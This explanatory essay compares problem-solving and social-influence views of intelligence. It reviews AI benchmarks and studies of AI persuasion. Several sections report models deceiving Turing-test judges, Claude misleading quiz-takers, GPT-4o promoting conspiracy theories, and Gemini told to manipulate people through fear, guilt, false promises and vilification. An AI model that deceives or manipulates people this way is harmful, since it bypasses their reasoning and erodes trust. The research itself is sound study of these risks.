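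Even if Mercier and Sperber are right, and Humphrey was right about primates in general, it doesn't follow that intelligence is the ability to influence others. Feathers probably evolved to keep dinosaurs warm or to attract mates, long before any animal flew with them, but an engineer who studies how they keep a gull in the air isn't mistaken about feathers. Similarly, if food turns out to be the main cause, a politician's skill at winning votes is still an ability, even though she may be using a brain that her ancestors developed to remember which fig trees were in fruit.

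How an ability evolved can still help explain its faults. Humphrey suggested that people who are used to negotiating tend to treat objects as if they would negotiate too. For example, a gambler keeps betting on red after a long run of losses, as if the wheel would eventually give in. If Humphrey is right, psychologists can use this history to work out where to look for errors, but it doesn't settle whether the gambler's persistence with people should count as part of his intelligence.

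Humphrey believed that intelligence had evolved for social life, but he defined it without mentioning society. In his definition, an animal is intelligent when it changes its behaviour "on the basis of valid inference from evidence", which is much closer to the problem-solving definition. He called for a laboratory test of social skill, perhaps with a mechanical partner that responded to the subject's moves, and predicted that it would also be a test of high-level intelligence. If he had defined intelligence as social skill, this prediction would have been true by definition.

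## What do AI benchmarks count as intelligence?

Humphrey wanted a mechanical partner that would test how well a person deals with others. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing had proposed roughly the reverse, a test in which a person judges a machine. It became the best-known test of machine intelligence, and a machine passes it by convincing the judge, falsely, that it is human.

### The Turing test

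In Turing's "imitation game", a judge exchanges typed messages with two witnesses, one human and one machine. Each tries to convince the judge that it is the human, and the machine passes if judges can't reliably tell which is which. Turing meant the test to be very broad, so the judge can ask about anything people can put into words, including sums and chess problems. Passing might therefore require many abilities, but the result depends only on the judge's verdict. Critics have called the test too easy, because judges make mistakes, and too hard, because the machine has to deceive while the human only has to be honest.

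In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-way version with 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online. Judges talked to both witnesses at once on a split screen for up to five minutes. The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. In some games the researchers told the model only to convince the judge that it was human. In others they also gave it the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human over 1,023 games.

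| Machine | With persona | Without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 | 56% | 38% |
| ELIZA | not tested | 23% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person, who was chosen only 27 per cent of the time. A year earlier, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported results from a simpler version of the test, in which each judge talked to a single witness. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time and real people 67 per cent of the time.

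The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success without adding to its knowledge of mathematics. Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of them, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The reasons they gave for their verdicts were mostly about style and the flow of the conversation. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from judges who noticed that a witness didn't know something an AI would know, so a model could fail the test by showing too much skill at algebra.

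Jones and Bergen call the Turing test an exacting measure of a model's ability to deceive people, which puts it much closer to the influence definition than to the problem-solving one. But it tests very little of what the influence definition requires. The model has to convince someone of only one thing, in a short chat, and that person loses nothing by being wrong. Fooling a judge for five minutes is also much easier than persuading her to lend you money. And the model's success is partly due to the researchers, who chose its persona after trying five sets of instructions on seven models.

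### Puzzles, exams and task lengths

AI developers now mostly compare their systems on tasks whose answers can be checked by computer or against an answer key. Three well-known examples are Chollet's visual puzzles, a very hard exam and a measure based on how long tasks take people.

Chollet's test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) reports that the strongest setting of GPT-5 scored about 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025. Developers have released much stronger models since, so that figure doesn't show what AI can do now.

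Humanity's Last Exam consists of difficult questions across many academic subjects, each with a definite answer. In the 2025 paper that introduced it, Phan and colleagues reported that no model reached 10 per cent on the full set of questions. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported that the model scored 74.2 per cent, though using tools.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. It measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 METR put the best model's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that the figure had been doubling roughly every seven months. As of late 2026, leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person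 a day or more.

None of the three benchmarks requires the system to change anybody's mind, and the talker would fail them all. METR's method could in principle cover influence, since settling a strike also takes a skilled negotiator a certain number of days, but testers would have to provide a strike for the system to settle.

### Why developers prefer checkable answers

AI benchmarks test problem-solving more than social skill partly because it costs less to test. A program can mark a million algebra answers for very little money, while a test of social skill usually needs people. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of social intelligence, reports that recruiting and training people to cast 17,676 votes cost $132,400, or about $7.50 a vote. The researchers work for Alibaba, a large company. A university group might not be able to afford to repeat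 the exercise for every new model.

Automatic scoring is also more consistent than human judgement, since two people may disagree about whether an apology was graceful but not about whether a sum is correct. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025), a survey of tests for models that handle images as well as text, concludes that cost rises steeply as tests move from recognising objects towards planning, creativity and social intelligence, and that reliability often falls because scoring depends more on judgement.

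AI models are still too poor at judging social replies to solve both problems. Wang and colleagues had experts compare pairs of replies in 152 social scenes, then asked other people and four AI models to do the same. Judges could say that the first reply was better, the second was better, both were good or both were bad. People matched the experts 84 per cent of the time, while the AI models matched them between 43 and 45 per cent of the time.

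The third reason, that a checkable answer can serve as a training signal, probably matters most because it affects what models become good at and not just what developers know about them. The model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to reason in the ways that led to correct answers. Benchmarks and training then reinforce each other, because developers train models on what they can check and treat the higher scores as evidence of progress. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) propose in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that a missing training signal explains why AI abilities are so uneven. They find that benchmarks concentrate on abilities that models have already mastered and leave others, including social reasoning and emotional intelligence, largely unmeasured.

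In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. For evidence, they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research projects and write papers, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the results.

Problem-solving and social influence both include some tasks that are easy to verify and others that are hard to verify, so the open-endedness of dealing with people doesn't necessarily mean that AI is falling behind in social influence too. For example, a car sale is easy to verify because the customer either pays or doesn't, while the quality of a research paper is hard to judge. Sales is a bad benchmark because it needs a supply of customers, who cost money and don't all behave alike. A company with millions of users already has that supply and can count what they click on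 or buy, so there may be a training signal for influence even if there are no good public benchmarks.

### Two definitions of AGI

Attempts to define AGI precisely enough to measure it also favor checkable answers. Hendrycks and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten domains, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and give each 10 points out of 100. A system that scores 100 counts as an AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57.

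Theory of mind is worth 2 points, under a heading for reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Rhythm and musical judgement are worth 1 point each, so together they count as much as theory of mind. In the sample theory of mind question, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The chips inside are mouldy, and the model has to say whether she is likely to know. GPT-4 got neither point and GPT-5 got both.

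Hendrycks and colleagues' list gives no points for influence. The nearest items are 3 points for clear writing and 3 for a voice that sounds natural and keeps a conversation flowing. A system could therefore score 100 without ever persuading anyone, and a system whose one great talent was persuasion would get no credit for it. Influence is missing partly because the list is based on CHC theory. Hendrycks and colleagues also set out to measure basic cognitive abilities rather than economically valuable know-how, and they might reasonably count salesmanship as know-how. That would treat persuasion, like plumbing, as something a general intelligence could learn if it needed to, but whether it could is an empirical question.

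Google DeepMind's framework gives social ability much more prominence. Eight of the ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues list are building blocks, such as perception, memory and reasoning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are "composite" faculties that draw on several building blocks, so the framework puts them on the same level, at least on paper.

Social cognition has three parts: reading social cues, theory of mind and social skills. The social skills are cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion. Burnell and colleagues note that deception and persuasion could each count as a harmful capability in some contexts. They don't say the same about negotiation, although it involves a lot of persuasion and some bluffing.

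The note leaves open what a developer should do with the score. If deception counts like any other skill, a system moves closer to AGI by getting better at deceiving people, and one that outperforms 99 per cent of people at every social skill must also be better than nearly everyone at deception. Excluding deception would mean that the framework no longer covers the whole of social cognition. A low score would also be ambiguous, because a model might do badly either because it can't deceive people or because its developer trained it to refuse. The score would again fail to separate ability from inclination. This is rarely a problem for a test of algebra, since few developers train their models to refuse such questions.

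### A system with no theory of mind

On the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, theory of mind is worth 2 points out of 100. A system that got no marks on theory of mind and full marks on everything else would score 98, and anyone who saw only the total would think it was nearly perfect. Such a system could prove theorems and name the emotion in a photograph of a face, but it would not understand that a person can't see into a sealed can.

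Burnell and colleagues don't add the ten faculties together. They compare the system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and report what share of them it beats on each faculty. They leave open how to combine the tasks within a faculty, so the result for this system depends on an assumption. Suppose the score for social cognition is a plain average of its three parts. The system gets

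(100 + 0 + 100) / 3 = 67

If the typical adult scores 80, the system is below the human median on a whole faculty, which Burnell and colleagues regard as a significant cognitive weakness. It passes if the typical adult scores only 60. The assumption also favors the system, because a person with no theory of mind would probably be bad at negotiating too.

A system with perfect theory of mind that can't persuade anyone would score 100 on the first scale and count as an AGI. In the DeepMind framework, persuasion is one of four social skills, and social skills are one of three parts of the faculty, so with equal weights persuasion makes up a twelfth of the score. The system would score 92, well above the typical adult, and would have to fail at three of the four social skills to fall below 80. A complete inability to persuade could therefore go unnoticed even in a framework that lists persuasion,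 unless evaluators report that skill separately.

### What averaging hides

Fourati objects to averages of this kind because they let strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. He thinks a general intelligence should be at least competent at everything essential, much as a car with a superb engine and no brakes is not an above-average car. He therefore replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages that differ in how harshly they treat weak scores. For n abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ, the formula is

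AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0 the formula is defined separately as the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean. A system that scores 100 on one ability and 25 on another gets 62.5 when p is 1, 50 when p is 0 and 40 when p is −1. A system that scores 62.5 on both gets 62.5 at every value of p. Fourati's overall score is the average result over all values of p from −1 to 1.

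On this measure, GPT-5 falls from an ordinary average of 58, by Fourati's figures, to 24, and GPT-4 falls from 27 to 7. Most of GPT-5's fall comes from its score of zero for storing new long-term memories. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16 with the number he chose, but would be about 25 with one a hundred times larger, which is still tiny. He also points out that 24 is much closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support for the measure, because percentages on different tests have no common scale and the scores would not have matched if the puzzles had been slightly easier.

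The principle is still sound, but it helps less than one might expect with the system that lacks theory of mind. That system scores 80 for reasoning and 100 in the other nine domains, so its ordinary average is 98, and its score on the stricter measure is about 97.8. The missing skill has almost no effect because the reasoning score already averages it with four others.

Fourati also notices this problem, and in an appendix he applies geometric means within the domains. Doing that here would cut the system's reasoning score from 80 to about 6 and its overall score on his measure to about 72. These lower scores are a much better warning, although the exact numbers again depend on what he substitutes for zero.

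No way of averaging can reveal a weakness in an ability that nobody tested. The system that can't persuade anyone still scores 100 under every formula because influence isn't tested. Fourati accepts that any such measure is only as good as the set of tests behind it. Adding influence as an eleventh domain of equal weight would lower that system's ordinary average to 91, so a reader could at least see that something was missing.

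### Is a question about people still a puzzle?

The story about Mary and the Pringles also appears in SimpleToM, a benchmark that Yuling Gu and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its 3,441 multiple-choice questions are about short stories in which a character lacks a piece of information. Some questions are about whether the character has that information, and others are about what she will do next or whether what she did was reasonable. Mary, for example, will presumably pay for the chips because she doesn't know about the mould. Gu and colleagues found that the models of the time were good at identifying what a character knew but much worse at using that to predict her behaviour.

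Answering these questions about people is much like solving any other puzzle. The story supplies all the facts, one answer is correct, and nothing the model writes affects Mary. A reader could get the right answer by reasoning that sealed cans are opaque and that people don't know what they can't see. Wang and colleagues complain that multiple-choice tests reduce social life to a choice among fixed options and leave out the context that makes social life hard.

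Such tests are still of some use. Chess problems, such as finding a checkmate in two moves, also have a single right answer and no opponent, and a player who can't solve easy ones will probably lose real games. A model that answers that Mary knows about the mould will probably make mistakes with customers too. But a real chess opponent tries to upset your plans, and a person who suspects that you are managing her may do the same. The experiments by Moore and colleagues with o3 also suggest that a low score on SimpleToM wouldn't show that a model is harmless.

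Social Arena gets closer to real interaction. Each of its 5,702 scenes ends when one character has to speak. In one, two former colleagues meet in a café. Alex's company has just raised a lot of money, while Jamie has worked three weekends in a row at the old firm and fears the next round of cuts. Jamie has just mentioned answering emails at two in the morning, and Alex has to reply. Two anonymous AI models each write what Alex is thinking and then what he says or does. At least three people choose the better version and explain why. Wang and colleagues use the results to rank 15 models with Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

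Nobody can answer this by elimination, because Alex could say many good things and far more bad ones. In the comments, people complained less about models misreading the characters than about how the models responded, such as failing to calm a conflict or leaving a matter unresolved. Gu and colleagues similarly found that models can infer what somebody thinks more easily than they can act on it.

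Even so, Social Arena measures influence only indirectly. The scene ends after the model writes one turn, so Jamie never replies and nobody learns whether he felt better. The voters are onlookers, and what impresses them may not work on Jamie. Voters also tend to favour replies that repair relationships, and Wang and colleagues filtered the scenes for safety and human values. A reply that persuaded Jamie to put his savings into Alex's company might therefore do badly, just as tests of emotional intelligence give no marks for manipulating a disappointed colleague. To find out whether a model can change minds, researchers have to measure people's beliefs or choices before and after it talks to them, and some have done so.

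Wang and colleagues conclude that social intelligence is "largely orthogonal" to problem-solving, meaning that skill at one does little to predict skill at the other. Their evidence is that some models match others on science and coding tests but rank well below them on Social Arena. A few pairs of models can't establish this, because two abilities can be correlated without matching in every case. Height and weight are correlated, for example, yet two people of the same height can have very different weights. The full ranking suggests that the two abilities are related. The top three models are large commercial ones, including GPT-5.1, and the bottom three are small models that would probably also do worse at mathematics.

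### Do AI models have a general factor?

The proper way to test whether AI benchmarks measure a common ability is to check whether models that score well on one benchmark also score well on others, as Spearman did with schoolchildren and school subjects. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected the scores of 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half the scores were missing, because developers stop reporting results on old benchmarks and the newer benchmarks didn't exist when older models were released. Eight of the benchmarks had enough models in common to compare in pairs. All 28 correlations were positive, with an average of 0.82.

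Nineteen models had complete scores on five tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. A single factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in those scores. In humans the figure is typically 40 to 60 per cent, so by this standard AI models have a stronger general factor than people do.

Much of that strength comes from models improving over time. Models from 2023 are worse at nearly everything than models from 2025, and this alone would make scores on all the tests rise together, as if Spearman had tested five-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds together. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the factor's share fell to 77 per cent. An earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac had put it at 66 per cent. They preferred to call the factor general achievement, not intelligence, because the tests depended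 so much on acquired knowledge.

The "fall" in the title is a drop in how much of the variation the factor explained, from 92 per cent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77 per cent among those from the following six months. Krakauer thinks this happened because developers had all been building bigger models with more data, and then began to specialise. That is plausible, but each period contains only seven models with complete scores, so one unusual model could change the figures a good deal. He found hints of a second factor among later models that reason at length before answering, but his statistical check didn't confirm it.

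He also reports that, after he removed the general factor, the five tests correlated negatively with one another, at −0.24 on average. He takes this to mean that models gain one ability at the expense of others. The average is not evidence of that, because all five tests depend on the general factor almost equally, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average from its scores. What remains must add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on others. With five tests, this produces an average correlation of about −0.25 whether or not a trade-off exists. The correlations between particular pairs of tests are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate science still correlated positively, as did school arithmetic and programming.

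Krakauer's analysis seems to include no test of influence. He names 13 of his 14 benchmarks, and those 13 test knowledge, common sense, mathematics, science, programming and following instructions. The closest thing to a social measure he mentions is Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the one they prefer. A chatbot can win votes there by being likeable as well as being right. Krakauer consulted Chatbot Arena but did not use it as a main source of scores, because its procedure differs from standard benchmarks.

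His general factor is therefore a factor of problem-solving and knowledge, much as g is in people. Adding influence scores to the table would show whether persuasive models also tend to be good at mathematics. The scores would have to come from the same models, and from enough models of similar age that release dates alone couldn't explain the result.

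## How well do AI systems influence people, and what makes them better at it?

Krakauer's table had no scores for influence, but since 2024 researchers have tested AI persuasion on more than 100,000 people, mostly in short typed conversations about politics. In that setting, the best AI systems now persuade people more than champion debaters do. It is less clear whether the training that makes a model better at solving problems also makes it persuasive.

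### How a persuasion experiment works

Participants first rate how strongly they agree with a statement, such as a proposed policy, from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each of them to talk to an AI persuader, a human persuader or, in the control group, neither. People in the control group often chat with an AI about something harmless instead. Afterwards they all rate the statement again, and some researchers ask a third time weeks or months later. Random assignment matters because people who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot may be easier to persuade than people who don't.

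Suppose every group starts with an average rating of 45. The group that talked to the persuasive AI ends at 60, the group that talked to humans ends at 55, and the control group, which nobody tried to persuade, ends at 47. The AI's effect is 60 − 47 = 13 percentage points, because subtracting the control group's rating removes the two-point change that happened without persuasion. The humans' effect is 8 points, so the AI's advantage is 5. If the AI group is at 49 some months later and the control group is still at 47, then 2 of the 13 points have lasted. The largest trial of AI against skilled humans produced numbers very similar to these invented ones.

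An average effect doesn't show how the change is spread across people. An average of 13 points could mean that everyone moved about 13 points, or that one person in five moved 65 points and the rest didn't.

### AI against human persuaders

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, arranged 600 short online debates in which 900 people argued with each other or with GPT-4. Each person defended an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent afterwards were 81 per cent higher than in ordinary debates between humans. Odds of 1.81 to 1 mean that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive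 than a human 64 per cent of the time. Without the details, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than humans. Humans who received the details did no better than humans who didn't.

This evidence that personal data makes AI more persuasive is now weaker than it first looked. In September, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) fixed a calculation error in *Author Correction*. With the right figures, GPT-4 with personal data was not significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 without it. The data may still have helped, and the best estimate is that it raised the odds by 49 per cent, but the experiment was too small to tell.

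The human debaters also had little reason to try hard, so in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid their persuaders for success. Most of the 1,242 participants in the main experiment took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who steered them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

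People gave the answer Claude argued for 68 per cent of the time, and the answer a human argued for 60 per cent of the time. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, the figures were 46 per cent for Claude and 35 per cent for humans. When the persuader argued for the right answer, they were 89 and 85 per cent. Claude's advantage was larger when it was misleading people, though humans had left little room for improvement on the right answers. Claude's influence faded during the quiz, probably because people noticed that it sometimes misled them, while the human persuaders' influence didn't fade. This suggests that measuring influence in a single conversation may overstate the influence of a persuader who can't be trusted.

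The hardest test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Its first three studies used ten British policy proposals as topics. The human persuaders included the top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours on average and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

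| Persuader | Number of persuaders | Effect on opinions (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI systems | 6 models | about 13 |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their conversations had worked and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation, but the improvement in their results was not statistically significant. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans.

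The AI did lose its lead, and only tied with the coached debaters, when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at the debaters' speed and length. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI had been writing about 294 words almost instantly. With these limits, the AI's factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups of humans and versions of the AI, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness, and whether the claims were true didn't seem to matter much.

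So the AI seems to have won by knowing a great deal and typing it quickly rather than by reading people unusually well. The chat window may have exaggerated this advantage, since the humans couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had become too small to detect.

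### Conspiracy beliefs

An earlier experiment found much longer-lasting effects. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked about 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, compared with people who had discussed something else, and the effect was just as large two months later. Many researchers had thought that such beliefs met a psychological need and that facts would hardly change them. The effect may have lasted because the replies were so specific. People might not easily forget a good answer to their own best argument, whereas they keep hearing new arguments about general issues such as taxes.

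Esther Boissin and colleagues repeated the result in 2025 and found that the conversations worked about as well when participants were told they were talking to a human expert as when they knew they were talking to an AI. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. It raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference. But the model became much worse at promoting conspiracies when the researchers told it to use only accurate information, which suggests that these conversations favor the truth only if whoever runs the model requires accuracy.

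### Getting people to act

All these results are about what people think, but the influence definition also covers what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to visit another website and give their name and email address. Talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

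The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Telling the model to argue from facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. The eight figures for signing are fairly close together, which would make a correlation with opinion change hard to detect, so not finding one is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated. A more informative result is that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing increased mostly among people who already had. Getting supporters to act is different from persuading opponents, and facts seem to help mainly with persuasion.

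The canvassers in the debating trial worked for a company that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. In another study, they and Claude Opus 4.6 asked people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving. The canvassers could not use their faces or voices, which may be a large part of their skill.

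### Google DeepMind's manipulation studies

Most of these experiments measure persuasion of any kind. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate manipulation, which they define as influence that deliberately bypasses a person's ability to reason. They tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health in each country.

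In the policy studies, people considered a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health studies, they chose between two invented food supplements. About a third of participants then read cards with one-sided arguments. The rest talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them in a particular direction. Gemini had instructions to use manipulative tactics with half of these people, and to pursue the goal without deceiving anyone or making things up with the other half.

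Akbulut and colleagues measured two changes in belief. People who started out opposed to the intended view "switched" if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. People who were neutral or already leaned toward that view "hardened" if they moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. Everyone could then act on their view by signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser, and by donating their bonus, investing it or spending it on a trial of the supplement. Participants learned only at the end that the charities and products were fictitious. The percentages below come from the researchers' counts, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

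| Subject and outcome | Cards | Gemini, goal only | Gemini, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46%* | 49%* |
| Policy: hardened | 47% | 55%* | 56%* |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39%* | 40%* |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62%* | 65%* |
| Finance: hardened | 17% | 42%* | 49%* |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
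| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60%* | 62%* |
| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
| Health: hardened | 58% | 50%* | 59% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini was far more effective than the cards in finance, moderately more effective in policy and hardly more effective in health. In health, the version given only a goal hardened fewer people's views than the cards did. Gemini's effect on behaviour was everywhere smaller than its effect on belief. Results also differed between countries. People in India, for example, were more willing to commit themselves or their money on health and policy, even though fewer had hardened their views.

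The researchers measured how often Gemini tried to manipulate people separately from how well it succeeded. Another AI model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and vilifying other groups. Gemini used at least one of them in 30.3 per cent of its messages when told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when given only a goal. Yet the outcomes in the policy studies were almost the same, with no detectable gain from the extra manipulative messages.

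Some tactics may have backfired. People changed their minds less in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it vilified other groups or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear when it was already failing to persuade. The counts are also approximate, because the model that did the counting classified 95 per cent of clear examples correctly but agreed with human raters on only 57 per cent of difficult ones. Still, a company that checked only how often its model used manipulative language would learn little about how much the model influences people.

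In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026), writing for DeepMind, concludes that success in one subject does not predict success in another. The studies tested a single model, so they support only the weaker claim that its advantage over the cards varied by subject. Researchers would have to compare several models to learn whether one that is good at manipulating investors will be bad at manipulating patients. Part of that variation came from the health cards, which imitated customer reviews and worked unusually well, making Gemini look worse by comparison. When told to manipulate, Gemini got more people to switch in health (55 per cent) than in policy (49 per cent). The weaker claim is still a good reason to test a model in each area where people will use it. DeepMind now tracks harmful manipulation as one of the dangerous capabilities in its safety framework.

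### What makes a model more persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, and varied the models' size, training and instructions. The table shows how much each change added to the effect on opinions.

| Change | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
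| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several draft replies, open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.4 |

Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text and then adjust its behaviour in post-training. The two versions of GPT-4o seem to have differed only in post-training, but the gap between them was 3.5 points, more than twice the 1.6 points gained from ten times as much computing power in initial training. A developer would need about 160 times the computing power to match that gap through size alone.

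Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two kinds of post-training aimed directly at persuasion. Training models to imitate the most successful conversations had no measurable effect. For the other method, they trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The persuading model then drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn, and the second model picked the best. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, also made small models considerably more persuasive by rewarding them for success in practice environments built from earlier conversations between humans.

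Personal information did very little to increase persuasion, even when the model knew a person's politics, initial opinion and reasons for holding it. This fits the corrected result from the GPT-4 debates. Years of private messages might have a larger effect, but nobody has tested that on this scale.

Making the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate. Instructing the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 per cent. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, but about 30 per cent of its claims were inaccurate. The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, because when the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but wasn't more persuasive. Accuracy more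 likely fell because a model that has to produce many factual claims runs out of true ones.

Telling a model to use facts may not make every model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to newer models and found no overall benefit. The instruction cut GPT-5's effect on the share of people taking its side from about 20 percentage points to 11. Without it, GPT-5 more often urged people to do something specific, such as call their representative. Conversations with such appeals changed opinions most, but this too is only a correlation, since a model may make these appeals once someone already agrees.

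### Does influence rise with problem-solving ability?

Larger models are usually better at solving problems, so the gain from computing power suggests that influence is partly a by-product of general ability. But the evidence for this comes mainly from open models that Hackenburg and colleagues had post-trained in the same way. Among commercial models, each with its own post-training, they found no reliable gain from size. This may be because a model must be able to hold a coherent conversation to persuade anyone, but extra ability beyond that matters much less. In an earlier experiment with written messages, larger models lost most of their advantage once the researchers allowed for basic competence, such as staying on topic, according to *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026).

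The best commercial models also rank differently on persuasion than on exams. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported that the model scored 50.7 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, about twice what OpenAI's o3 had scored that spring. But Grok 4 was the least persuasive of four leading models that Chen and colleagues tested that November. On the minimum wage, it shifted the share of people taking its side by 10.7 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for Gemini 3, 14.5 for GPT-5 and 16.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In their earlier experiment, Grok 4 had done about as well as GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering.

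Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that gains in general ability are making models more persuasive. Their main evidence is that the new models beat campaign advertisements, which an older model had only matched. On immigration, the conversations moved 20 per cent of people on average, while a campaign video moved 13.5 per cent. But the newer models differed from older ones in post-training as well as general ability. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* found no significant differences between the GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 families, though it had only three to five studies of each.

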